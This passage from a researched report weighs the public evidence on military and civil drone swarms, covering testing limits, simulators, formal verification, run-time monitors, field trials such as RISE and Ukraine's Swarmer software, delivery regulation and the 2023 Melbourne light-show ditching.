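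The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Three thousand missions over farmland in summer are weak evidence about missions over a town in winter. A new software version can also invalidate the result. Most of the old evidence still counts if engineers have changed only the colour of a warning on the supervisor's screen, but much of it may not if they have retrained the recognition software.

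A team that flies ten missions a day and makes a major update every month flies only about 300 missions on each version. That is enough to show a failure rate below 1%, but not below 0.1%. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, a paper on American weapons testing, describes the broader problem that continuous software updates now strain testing methods developed for hardware that stays the same.

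### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator can run thousands of missions after every update, including ones that would be too dangerous to fly, but its results apply only to the conditions it simulates. If it leaves out an event that ruins one real mission in 200, the swarm could complete 3,000 simulated missions without a failure and still fail in real use at least five times as often as the customer allows.

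In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) developed collision-avoidance software on simulated drones with a perfect radio network, then tested it outdoors on eight quadrotors. On average, each real drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. Two of the eight had much more variable radio delays than the others, although all had identical equipment and software. The first flights also showed that a calculation with a limit of 5 milliseconds could take 15, because the program started another round whenever any time was left. The team corrected this before the second set of flights.

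Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on swarms and multi-robot systems from five years of major conferences. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1% tested more than three drones. Most published results about large swarms therefore come from simulators and laboratories, where radio and positioning work unusually well.

Radhika Nagpal, a computer scientist who worked on the thousand-robot experiments, said in the Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm* that "a simulation can only go so far". The physical robots helped her team recognise failures that occur only in large groups. Simulators are very useful for finding faults but much less useful for proving that none remain. Teams can improve simulators by comparing them with real flights, as the OFFSET researchers did with their traffic jams.

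### Mathematical proof

Formal verification offers stronger evidence, a mathematical proof that a system never breaks a stated rule. The proof covers every behaviour that the mathematical model allows. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) explains that this is attractive for swarms because a field test or simulation covers only one instance of the swarm's behaviour.

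In model checking, a computer examines every situation the model can reach. A newer survey, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025), counted 117 papers that described a robotic system as a set of states with transitions between them. Only 12 used differential equations, the usual way to describe continuous movement. State-based models are well suited to checking whether a drone can ever drop its blanket before it has permission, but less suited to checking how close two drones will come in a gust of wind.

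The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of drones. Suppose each drone is always waiting, flying out, searching, returning or landing. Ten drones can combine these five modes in about 9.8 million ways. For 100 drones, the number of combinations has 70 digits, even before counting differences in position, battery charge and messages.

If the drones are identical, a computer may only need to track how many are in each mode, which reduces the number of combinations for 100 drones to 4.6 million. These counts are enough to check whether the number of searching drones can ever fall below ten, but not whether two drones will collide, because that depends on their positions.

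A proven guarantee can also fail in practice because the model behind it is too simple. The counting rule that Gauci and colleagues used has been proven to always settle on the right numbers in a finite time, but the proof leaves out the rare errors that kept the real network of 1,000 robots from settling.

### Checking the swarm in flight

Phillips and colleagues kept the number of possibilities manageable by checking only the next four seconds of flight. Every half second, each drone calculates a box containing all the positions it could reach in those four seconds, given its speed and GPS error, and broadcasts the box to the others. If another drone's box overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear. The boxes are deliberately too large, so a drone sometimes stops unnecessarily.

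To test the collision-detection software, Phillips and colleagues had the ground station order all the drones to the same point at the same height. The software detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened. If the trials were independent, this result would rule out a miss rate above about 2%. They probably weren't, because drones in the same flight shared the same weather and radio conditions, and the team made only six flights with the full swarm.

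Computing power barely limits the method. Phillips and colleagues calculated that the small computer on each drone could check nearly 4,000 drones every half second, but the radio network would be overloaded with far fewer. They also estimated that a drone has a 99% chance of receiving at least one of five consecutive messages, since 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99. This assumes that losses are independent, but a single interruption of just over two seconds could block all five messages. In the second set of flights, the slowest message took 2.8 seconds to arrive, which used up most of the four-second warning. Even at 99%, a swarm that faced 100 potential collisions on a mission would fail to detect one of them on average.

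A run-time monitor is a fairly simple program that checks a more complicated one and switches to a safe action when it detects danger. Engineers can then use planning software they cannot fully verify, as long as the monitor and the safe action are dependable.

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that runs on separate hardware in each drone. It rates the drone's navigation, propulsion and communications as normal, degraded or failed. The other drones receive these ratings and can take over its tasks. For a search over thinly populated land, the target is less than one uncontrolled crash in ten million flight hours.

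No flight test could demonstrate this directly, because by the rule of thumb it would take 30 million hours without a crash, or 34 years with 100 drones flying day and night. Giacomossi and colleagues calculate that the design can reach the target if the monitor catches more than 99.91% of flight-critical faults. Engineers could demonstrate that rate on the ground by introducing about 3,300 representative faults, provided the monitor caught every one.

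Reliability here also depends on failures being independent. The design has two navigation channels, each of which fails about once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if just 1% of failures disable both channels, the drone will lose navigation about once in a million hours, which is ten times the allowed rate. Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge the risk of common causes. They have designed the system and calculated its reliability, but have not yet tested it on hardware.

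An action that is safe for one drone can also cause trouble when 100 drones take it at once. In this design, a drone with poor satellite positioning lands, and a drone that loses contact with the swarm returns to base. If jamming covered the whole valley, all 100 drones might land at the same time, wherever they were. If the swarm's network failed, they might all fly home and crowd the landing area. Designers could stagger the returns or assign the drones different heights, but they would have to arrange this before the network failed.

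A monitor on each drone can also miss violations by the group, such as a divided swarm exceeding its shared cap on engagements. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a monitor for rules that apply to the whole mission. The monitor reports "unknown" when evidence doesn't arrive, which is useful to a supervisor who might otherwise assume that the swarm was following the rules. The paper's tests were all in simulation.

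Monitors work best for rules about place, time and number. A short program can check whether a drone is inside its permitted area or too close to its neighbour, but no program that simple can check whether a pickup truck is civilian, because it would need to recognise vehicles better than the software it was checking.

### How ready the Pentagon's testers are

Before buying a swarm, armed forces need specialists who can judge all this evidence. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that systems with little or no human involvement pose new challenges for testers. It recommends testing them repeatedly as their abilities grow, which makes sense for software that keeps changing.

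The facilities for such tests are incomplete. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic trials of major weapons. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported in January 2025 that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and other new technologies. DOT&E's later annual report, *Test and Evaluation Resources*, shows that important gaps remain. The office asks for permanent test environments where several uncrewed systems can operate together, with their own radio frequencies and recording equipment, as well as credible simulators for autonomous systems and more people who can analyse enough data to quantify the risks of AI.

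The Pentagon's testing policies have not caught up either. In December 2025, GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that policies for the purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely failed to call for early involvement of testers, repeated testing, or digital twins (software copies of a physical system). Policies for software and urgent purchases were somewhat better. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

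Meanwhile, the testing office has shrunk. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered it to cut staff and any work the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. The remaining staff told GAO that they still had more work than before, or had to oversee weapons outside their expertise. They warned that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also feared that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some required tests.

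## What military trials and wars have shown

Independent testers have measured few military swarms, so most of the public evidence comes from the companies that build them and the forces that fly them. Six questions make their accounts easier to compare:

1. How many drones flew?
2. How many finished their tasks, and how many crashed or dropped out?
3. How many people took part, including those who prepared and recovered the drones?
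4. What did the drones decide without a person?
5. Did jamming or anything else disrupt the radio links or satellite positioning?
6. Who did the measuring?

Companies and armed forces readily publish how many drones they flew but rarely how many finished, and a large number means little without that second figure. The Naval Postgraduate School's account of its 50-drone flight in 2015 is an exception.

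### 174 vehicles at Fort Campbell

The most detailed account of a large military trial comes from the last OFFSET exercise, in November 2021. Two teams each built a complete swarm for it. The workload study by Adams and colleagues followed the team led by Raytheon BBN. The other team, from Northrop Grumman, tested a system called RISE and reported in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that one operator controlled 174 vehicles at once, 70% of DARPA's target of 250.

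Only 84 of the 174 vehicles were aircraft. The other 90 were wheeled robots, which are easier to supervise because they can stop and wait for help when lost, while a hovering drone uses up its battery. For drones, the trial therefore supports a figure closer to 84 than to 174.

The operator worked from a rooftop with a laptop and a mouse, and drew plans on a map of the mock town. In one opening plan, three winged aircraft scanned the town from high up. A minute later, quadcopters began searching three marked zones, and a minute after that, wheeled robots set off along two drawn routes. The operator needed only nine commands and 14 drawn points, lines and areas to send out every available vehicle. The digital map left out the trees, so during preparation the operator had to mark no-go zones around them by hand.

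The vehicles bid for jobs according to their position, battery level and condition, much as in the auctions described earlier, but a central program chose the winners. The team preferred central control because it reduced radio traffic and made it clear which vehicle would do what. However, nobody could command the vehicles if that program stopped. The team planned to run the program on the vehicles themselves. At an earlier exercise, the company Heron Systems had shown a decentralised version, in which a vehicle out of contact with the operator could still receive tasks through its neighbours.

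The operator also had a lot of help. A commander decided what the swarm should do, and the operator turned those decisions into commands. A "health engineer" dealt with faults in individual vehicles and in the network, while a field operations officer organised deployment, recovery and safety. Eight or nine others handled the vehicles and watched for danger, and an engineer from the radio supplier assisted. Including the operator, there were 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or one person for every 12 or 13 vehicles, not counting the staff who ran the exercise.

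The team had developed these roles over several exercises and found that each was about as much as one person could handle. The health engineer matters most for the figure of 174, because individual faults take up much of a supervisor's time and the operator could hand them off. The Naval Postgraduate School had divided the work in much the same way when it flew its 50 drones.

DARPA's scenario had four phases: scouting the town, fighting around the main targets, raiding buildings and seizing ground. The RISE swarm took part mainly in the scouting. The later phases required robots to enter buildings by themselves, and the swarm's wheeled robots could not determine their positions or sense their surroundings accurately enough to do so. The trial is therefore good evidence that one operator can send a large group to search a town, but it is little evidence of whether one operator could direct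 the same group in a more complicated mission.

The swarm scouted fairly well. In a run with 100 vehicles, it found about 600 objects in the first 20 minutes. As with the Raytheon team, printed tags stood in for the objects, and 1,901 were spread around the site. The Navy centre that ran the exercise recorded the finds with its own software, so the count did not rely only on the developers.

Failures are harder to assess. The team brought 274 vehicles for two weeks, and some collided with obstacles or developed faults. Technicians repaired many on site, and the number in use rose from shift to shift until 174 ran together, so at least 64% of the fleet was usable at that point. The true share was probably higher because other vehicles were on standby, but the team did not publish how many of the remaining 100 were broken. It also did not report how many of the 174 completed their tasks.

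Most task failures occurred because a vehicle misjudged its position or could not find its way. Other vehicles then had to take over, or the commander had to change the plan. At times, faults and missing automation left the operator with no useful command to give, and vehicles stood idle. A count of vehicles under one person's control can include idle ones, so reports should also give the number that were working. The team considered the operator's awareness of the situation sufficient but did not test it as the FleetScape researchers did, by freezing the display and asking questions.

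In the early trials, concrete buildings created large dead zones for the team's Wi-Fi. The team changed to a mesh network, in which vehicles relay one another's messages, but the standard messaging software made the network almost unusable with more than a few dozen vehicles, so the team had to write its own. It also kept a separate emergency channel through which the operator could make every aircraft land immediately. The final exercise tested the network around buildings and with large numbers of vehicles, but apparently not against deliberate jamming, since the published account describes none.

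Maintaining the fleet was also a large job. The team could send new software to 50 vehicles in 5 to 15 minutes, so updating all 274 in batches would take about 30 to 90 minutes. Technicians also had to calibrate the flight controllers, and vehicles that were supposed to be identical sometimes behaved differently. Sentien Robotics, another participant, brought a trailer that stored, charged, launched and recovered drones automatically. A trailer like this could replace some of the ground crew, but this one had only two landing pads, so it was better suited to a few drones flying in turn than to a mass launch.

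### Demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

The recent demonstrations use newer technology, but much less information is available about them. The table includes the RISE trial for comparison, and a dash marks an unknown.

| Trial | Vehicles | People | What the software decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, Fort Campbell, November 2021 | 174, of which 84 aircraft | 13 or 14 | which vehicle did which job, and its route | developers' paper and organisers' recordings |
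| Saab, Sweden, January 2025 | 10 | one operator, ground crew unknown | — | film and company statement |
| AUKUS armies, Britain, 2026 | — | — | — | army article |
| Thales SwarmMaster, June 2026 | — | one operator | — | press report |
| Shield AI, Oklahoma, June 2026 | — | — | routes and allocation of targets | press retelling of a company announcement |
| China | about 200 | one soldier | — | press reports |

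A spokesperson for Saab, which helped design the control software for Sweden's ten quadcopters, told Gosselin-Malo that the drones carry different sensors and that one operator can give tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone. If soldiers can command a swarm from a phone, the commands must be simple and the software must handle most of the control. But Sweden's film of a successful flight doesn't show how the other drones would react if one dropped out.

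Gosselin-Malo also points out that small drones of this kind usually fly for only about 30 minutes. Keeping ten in the air would take 20 fresh batteries an hour, so a soldier with a phone would need somebody to change the batteries, or a machine like the trailer at Fort Campbell.

In 2026 the armies of AUKUS, a security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, held a three-week drone swarm experiment near Copehill Down. According to the British Army, the three countries' swarms could share information almost at once. A British swarm sent what it had found to a British server, which passed it on to an American and an Australian server. The countries spent the first two weeks preparing and took turns flying in the third.

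Sharing data between allies is useful, and the armies also had to agree on what the drones were allowed to do. But the British Army's article gives no number of drones or operators, so the experiment adds no evidence on how many drones one person can supervise. The armies plan to mix real and virtual drones next year to reach the size of swarm they might use in combat, which suggests that the 2026 swarms were much smaller.

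The flight trials of Thales's SwarmMaster that Aviation Week reported in June are probably too recent to have produced a failure rate.

In Shield AI's test in Oklahoma, a large drone, the V-BAT, flew high up as a relay between the ground station and faster Hornet drones from another manufacturer. When jamming interfered with the direct signal to the Hornets, the V-BAT passed on new tasks and coordinates, according to InternetUA. DARPA's CODE aircraft worked without any link, but the Hornets still received messages through the V-BAT and might have lost that connection if the V-BAT had failed or moved out of range.

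All these details appear to come from the company. InternetUA's article retells a report by RBC-Ukraine, which relied on the trade site Defence Blog. The developers describe one soldier giving tasks to a whole fleet, so the system still has an operator, although the article's headline says one is no longer needed.

Reports from China say one soldier controlled about 200 drones, which would be more than twice as many aircraft as RISE had in use at once. But the number alone doesn't show whether the soldier directed a search, started a programmed flight or watched while colleagues dealt with problems. At Fort Campbell, "one operator" meant a team of 13 or 14, and the Chinese soldier may well have had a similar team.

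Saab's film, the British Army's article and the accounts of Shield AI's test include no failure rate. The RISE team published vehicle counts and described the faults, but did not calculate a rate. This matters because organisers can choose which flight to show. A swarm that fails half the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in three attempts, and a film of that success looks the same as a film of a reliable swarm.

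Some of the most useful information about failures has reached the public in other ways, such as through a journalist's report on the Pentagon trial in which software proposed attacking white pickups. Auterion's attack on an old tank and the Swedish drone's strike reveal more about who chose the target than about how many drones one person can manage.

### Swarmer's software in Ukraine

War tests drones against real jamming and bad weather, with tired crews, in ways no demonstration can match. But the records are poor, because units keep their losses secret and companies publicise their successes. The best-known case is software from the company Swarmer. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, is based largely on interviews with a senior Ukrainian officer and Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko.

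Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines, about a year before the report, and later used it to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The officer's unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight, and Swarmer had tested it with 25. Analysts told the newspaper they knew of no earlier routine use of swarm technology in combat.

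On a typical mission, one drone scouts and two carry bombs. The operator sets an area, and the drones decide among themselves which one attacks and when. They can adjust if one runs low on battery. This is coordination on a small scale, since each drone's actions depend on the condition of the others.

The officer said that such a mission takes three people, a planner, an operator and a navigator, and would take nine without the software. That is a large reduction in crew for an army short of soldiers, but three people for three drones is still one person per drone. If the same crew could manage eight drones, each person would account for fewer than three, compared with 12 or 13 vehicles per person in the RISE trial. Kupriienko is right that one pilot can work with many drones, but counting only the pilot leaves out the rest of the crew.

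Three drones may also be all that a mission needs. A crew attacking one trench has little use for 25, even if the software could handle them. The usual number is therefore weak evidence of a limit on how many drones one person can supervise, but it does show that most units with the software have not yet had enough reason, or enough drones, to use many more than three.

*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the same reporting with some further details, reports that the software is designed to manage 690 drones. That is about 28 times as many as in the largest test and 230 times as many as in the usual mission. The program may well have room for 690 entries in its list of drones, but the network could still limit the swarm's size. The officer said that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, as the RISE vehicles had. That kind of problem may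 appear only when many drones fly together.

Swarmer was preparing a test with more than 100 drones in September 2025. In August 2026, Artem Veselov's *Drone Swarms*, an analysis for the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, still described combat use as tactical and referred to groups of three, eight and 25 drones. Either Swarmer's software has not yet controlled larger groups in combat, or nobody has publicly reported it.

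The two accounts of Swarmer's system differ on what the operator approves. In To Vima's account, the operator approves a mission, giving the drones an area to search and ordering them in advance to attack once they find an enemy position. In *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator approves an engagement, ordering a strike on a target marked in the scouting drone's video. Swarmer says that a person ultimately decides whether to fire, which fits the second account better but doesn't rule out an order given in advance. The accounts may differ because units use the software in different ways.

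The operator can send messages only once a minute, which gives the enemy less opportunity to interfere. This also delays any order to abort by 30 seconds on average and a minute at worst. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 450 metres in 30 seconds. The operator can stop an attack when the drone is still far from its target, but probably not in the final seconds, so most of the supervision has to happen before the attack begins.

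The software also makes each drone more expensive, a drawback in a country that produced more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and loses many of them. A reusable bomber can spread the extra cost over many flights, but for a single-use drone the cost is justified only if that one mission needs fewer crew or is more likely to succeed.

### What a hundred thousand missions could mean

Swarmer's own total is much larger than any figure in the newspaper report. In May 2026, the company's president, Alex Fink, cited more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, across nearly 50 military units, according to a transcript from the stock-market site MarketBeat (2026). Fink also co-wrote the CEPA commentary, which gave the same total in September. The number of missions almost certainly rose in those four months, so "more than 100,000" is evidently a rounded minimum and can't show how fast use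 is growing.

The figure of 100,000 missions by May 2026 is also hard to reconcile with the officer's account. If 50 units had each used the software about as often as his unit had by September 2025, they would have flown a little over 5,000 missions in total. To reach 100,000 by May 2026, each unit would then have had to fly about eight missions a day for eight months. That is possible, but it would be a very large increase.

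There may be a more ordinary explanation. The officer's unit may have used the software unusually little, or the total may include missions in which the software helped a single drone navigate without GPS. In their commentary, Fink and Westlake write that the software "supported" the missions, a word that would cover such flights. The company could settle the matter by publishing how many missions involved at least two drones that divided the work.

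Even the full total would not measure reliability, because a mission count includes failures as well as successes unless the company separates them. Swarmer may well have flown enough missions to make a very good estimate of its software's failure rate, but it has not published one.

### Supply flights and bombing raids

The group-controlled supply flights of autumn 2026 are a better example of routine use, although their drones do not clearly form a swarm. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The drones take off one after another, and the operator can switch between them with one click before taking manual control in the final minutes.

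The ministry doesn't give the number of deliveries, drones, operators or losses, so the doubling could be from 10 deliveries to 20 or from 300 to 600. The battalion may also have received more drones that month, flown shorter routes or had better weather, and there is no similar battalion without the system for comparison. The claim is still plausible, because a pilot who no longer has to fly each drone all the way can start the next delivery sooner.

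Manual control of the final stage also limits how many drones one person can supervise. If each delivery takes three minutes of the operator's time and a round trip takes 30 minutes, the operator can complete 20 deliveries an hour and keep ten drones busy, even if the software could guide more. Allowing for the spare time a supervisor needs, the number falls to about seven. Staggering the launches helps because the drones then arrive one after another. Automating the final stage would raise the limit much more than adding drones would.

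The drones fly without GPS, so jamming it will not send them off course. But the operator still needs a working radio link for the final minutes, and the ministry credits secure communications for part of the drones' resistance to jamming. An enemy can try to block those communications too, so the ministry's claim that flying without GPS lets the drones "remain invulnerable" to electronic warfare is too strong.

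*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that another Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, assigns a whole raid of five bombers to one pilot because it, too, is short of people. The 2007 research also arrived at five drones per person for drones that need many decisions. The match may be a coincidence, since five may simply be the raid size the unit chose.

One person can supervise more drones when each needs less attention. RUSI describes how one operator or ground team can use a planning app to direct tens of winged drones on long-range attacks. Those drones mostly follow planned routes, so the operator makes few decisions about each, as with the cruise missiles in the 2007 comparison.

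### Operation Spiderweb and Russian salvos

Operation Spiderweb is the most successful attack that people have called a swarm. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones that it had hidden deep inside Russia to strike air bases thousands of kilometres from Ukrainian territory. The drones had some autonomy, including autopilot software and machine vision, but Veselov finds that they did not act as a collective. The planning took 18 months, and he attributes the attack's success to the choice of targets, deception and the positioning of the drones.

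President Volodymyr Zelensky said at the time that Operation Spiderweb had involved as many operators as drones. The operation is therefore evidence that a large coordinated attack does not require one person to control many aircraft, contrary to a common assumption about swarms. Ukraine coordinated the attack with preparation and a large number of pilots. Such an attack would be hard to repeat every week, since each one would need new hiding places and an enemy who had not learned from the last.

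Russia makes thousands of Shahed-type attack drones a month and sends hundreds at a time, mixed with decoys on varied routes. These raids fail the test for a different reason. According to Veselov, each drone generally follows its assigned route, and there is no public evidence that the drones exchange targets or reorganise after losses. Some decoys may relay radio signals, which would be one component of a swarm, but drones that share a network don't necessarily change their tasks when others are shot down.

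Observers on the ground sometimes cannot tell a salvo of independently flown drones from a swarm, because a planner can time a hundred separate flights to arrive together from several directions. If a quarter of the drones are lost on the way, a swarm could redirect the rest to the most important targets, whereas a salvo would leave the lost drones' targets untouched or hit them less often. To prove that a swarm took part in a raid, an observer would need the drones' radio messages, their software or a record of how their routes changed.

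### Claims about Gaza and Iran

In 2021, Israeli military officials told local media that they had used a swarm of small drones to find, identify and attack militants in Gaza, To Vima reports. If their description is right, this was the first use of a drone swarm in combat, before Ukraine's. The report does not give the number of drones or operators, or how the drones divided the work.

The Israeli military doesn't appear to have discussed swarms since then, and it declined to comment to the newspaper. Some drone experts take the silence as a sign that the technology ran into trouble. Secrecy would explain it equally well, since an army with a working swarm would have reason to keep quiet. The claim is credible enough to mention, but there is too little evidence to conclude from it what swarms can do.

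Claims that swarms fought in the 2026 Iran war need the same caution. Attack drones arriving together in large numbers could easily be a salvo, as in Russia's raids on Ukraine. Showing that they were a swarm would require evidence that the drones changed their tasks in response to one another.

### Have swarms been used in war?

Commentaries for RUSI and CEPA appear to contradict each other on the use of drone swarms in Ukraine. Tollast (RUSI) finds no use on a meaningful scale, while Fink and Westlake (CEPA) open with the claim that Ukraine already uses them.

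Fink and Westlake describe much the same practice as Tollast. In their account, software helps one operator's drones decide which of them is best placed to continue the mission. Tollast would call this single-operator, multi-platform operation. He told the Wall Street Journal that Ukraine's attacks fell short of what many people would consider a full swarm, which might have hundreds of drones that move together and react by themselves. But he added that "even a small level of autonomous teaming would be impressive".

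If a swarm only requires drones to adjust to one another in flight, Swarmer's groups of three probably qualify, but a supply group whose routes all come from a single planning program probably doesn't. The supply flights may still matter more for increasing the number of drones per person, because they are easier to expand.

Fink and Westlake also soften their opening claim later, writing that Ukraine is "developing this model in combat". Tollast could probably accept this more cautious statement, since he sees signs in Ukraine that uncrewed vehicles are beginning to work as a system and thinks this may lead to the combat swarm.

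Veselov's analysis comes closest to reconciling the two positions. He defines a swarm as a group of autonomous systems on a common mission with limited human control, and he finds elements of real swarm behaviour in Swarmer's software. But he concludes that neither Ukraine nor Russia has used coordinated autonomy at scale. Russia uses large numbers of drones that don't coordinate with each other, and Ukraine has achieved some coordination in small groups.

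Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) appeared in June, when Ukrainian units had already been using Swarmer's software in attacks for months. Analysts learned of those attacks only in September. The institute's general judgment may still have been right, since a few small groups do not amount to a revolution. But both sides have reasons to hide what works, so a lack of public evidence is a poor guide to what they are using.

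Most of the disagreement is about wording, but it also depends on how many of Swarmer's 100,000 missions involved several drones that divided tasks among themselves. If most did, it would be hard to argue that Ukraine has not used small swarms on a meaningful scale. Tollast's judgment would hold, even under a generous definition of a swarm, if most missions involved a single drone with better navigation. Fink's position at Swarmer gives him access to the figures that could settle this, but also a commercial interest in how people interpret the total.

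The public figures for Ukraine and the largest well-documented trial do not show that one person can supervise a hundred drones in combat. The figures for Ukraine are three to eight drones for coordinated attacks, five for a raid under one pilot, and tens only where the drones mostly follow planned routes. The trial had 84 aircraft in use at once, but it took place in a town without reported jamming and had a team of at least 13 people.

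## What delivery fleets and light shows add

Armed forces seldom publish how often their drones fail, but civil operators must report serious accidents, and outside investigators can then examine the drones' logs and recordings of the supervisor's screen. Deliveries and light shows therefore provide some of the best evidence on what happens when a few people are responsible for many drones, although accident reports contain more about harm than about the supervisor's everyday work.

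Accident counts also leave out many failures. Under Part 107, the American rules for small drones, a pilot must report an accident within ten days if it seriously injures somebody or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. A company that loses 50 drones in a lake with nobody on it may have nothing to report under this rule, though its permit may require more reporting.

### One supervisor and a delivery fleet

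For a typical delivery, software chooses a drone and plans its route. The drone flies to the customer, lowers the package on a line or drops it by parachute, and returns. The supervisor watches the flights on a map, along with the weather and other air traffic. If something goes wrong, the supervisor can stop further launches, call drones back or order them to land, but rarely steers one.

In 2019, Wing, a sister company of Google, became the first drone company to receive an American air carrier certificate, which let one pilot fly up to five drones at a time. Regulators tend to be cautious when they first permit a new kind of operation. An approved ratio is better evidence of how many drones one person can supervise than a company's ambitions are, but it reflects a judgment about acceptable risk for one aircraft in one place, and the company may never assign that many drones to a pilot.

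Long safety records have a different weakness, which is that they don't show how often supervisors had to intervene. Zipline, which has delivered blood by drone in Rwanda since 2016, completed its millionth delivery in 2024. If a company flies a million deliveries without seriously injuring anyone, it has good evidence that its true rate of serious injuries is below about three per million deliveries. But it could have achieved that record with drones that almost never needed help, or with supervisors who rescued thousands of flights.

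A regulator needs to know how often supervisors step in to work out how many drones one person can supervise. Suppose a delivery takes 20 minutes and one flight in 100 needs 2 minutes of attention. A supervisor who is busy 70% of the time could then look after 700 drones. If one flight in ten needs that attention, the number falls to 70, even though both fleets could have the same accident record.

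Even 70 drones would be too many in a sudden storm if the supervisor had to deal with each one separately. The supervisor needs a single command for the whole fleet, and each drone needs a safe place to go when it gets that command.

### What regulators ask for

Part 107 normally allows a person to fly only one drone at a time, and only within sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive both limits, and American light shows fly under such waivers. Delivery companies have needed their own case-by-case approvals.

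In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, general rules for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would divide the pilot's job between an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who watch the flights and step in when necessary. The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator. Manufacturers would have to test their aircraft and declare that they meet standards the FAA accepts, while operators would have to train their staff and keep records. A delivery company could use a simplified permit for up to 100 active drones and would need a certificate, with closer oversight, for more. The 100-drone limit applies to the company's fleet, not to the number one person may supervise.

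Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to finish the Part 108 rule, and a White House office had been reviewing the final text since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported the day after the deadline that the FAA had missed it. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* expect the rule to be only a starting point for commercial-scale flying.

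One of the disputed parts would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to Part 108 drones in some circumstances, though not near airports, in the busiest airspace or over the most densely populated areas. This would shift some of the hardest avoidance work from drones and their supervisors to pilots, who may struggle to see a small drone. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January. Ryan also cites a later finding by Congress's auditors that the agency's plans for preventing collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft have gaps.

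The European Union sorts drone flights by risk. A light show or delivery fleet usually falls into the "specific" category, in which the operator must assess the risks and obtain an authorisation. In the usual method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), the applicant first estimates the danger to people on the ground, mainly from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the danger of meeting other aircraft. The two estimates together place the operation on one of six levels. Higher levels require stronger evidence, ranging from the operator's own declaration to checks by an outside body. The evidence covers the drones and their supervisors, including whether the supervisors have trained as a crew and whether their displays suit the job.

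At SORA's third level, each drone should go out of control no more than about once in 1,000 flight hours, and at the fourth no more than once in 10,000. At those limits, a company with 100 drones constantly in the air would lose control of one every 10 hours at the third level and every 100 hours at the fourth. Its drones would also log 3,000 flight hours in 30 hours. That is enough to demonstrate the third level if failures are independent, but all those hours could be flown in the same good weather.

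Neither system sets a maximum number of drones per person. The company proposes how it will staff the operation, and the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. This is sensible, since the right number depends so much on the aircraft and the task, but it means there is no legal limit to use as an estimate of how many drones one person can supervise.

### Two minutes over Melbourne

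Light shows put far more drones under one person than deliveries do. On 14 July 2023, an Australian company launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* is an unusually detailed account of a supervisor losing a large group, because the bureau had a recording of the control computer's screen and of what the crew said.

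Each drone followed its own list of timed waypoints. Corrected satellite signals gave it a position accurate to centimetres, but it had no sensors for avoiding its neighbours, which could be as close as 1.5 metres. The control computer issued a warning only when a drone was more than 0.8 metres from its planned position, so two neighbours drifting towards each other could collide before either triggered a warning.

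The manufacturer's wind limit was 15.6 knots. In the 40 minutes before launch, the crew measured 12 to 14 knots on the ground. The pilot pointed out that nobody had measured the wind at the height of the show, but the crew took no more readings. In the show area, the drones flew into winds of more than twice the limit.

| Seconds after the launch command | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 25 | 45 drones are out of position |
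| about 55 | another 78 have drifted out of position |
| 56 | the group starts moving out over the water |
| 88 | the pilot orders the drones to hold position but has not selected any |
| 93 | a second order reaches every drone still in contact |
| 100 | the pilot notices one drone flying away |
| 135 to 155 | the computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The pilot had about two minutes between the first warnings and the loss of most of the group. Spending 5 seconds on each of the first 123 drones out of position would have taken more than ten minutes, as long as the show.

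The emergency procedures suited a fault in one drone. If a drone's autopilot failed, the pilot was to send it home and, if that didn't work, fly it back by hand. Up to ten drones reported this fault at once, and the pilot had never seen more than one report it at a time. Sending the whole group home would probably have caused collisions, because the drones could not avoid one another. Ordering them to hold position was reasonable, but the wind was too strong for them to do it. The best chance to save the group was probably in the first minute, before it left the launch site.

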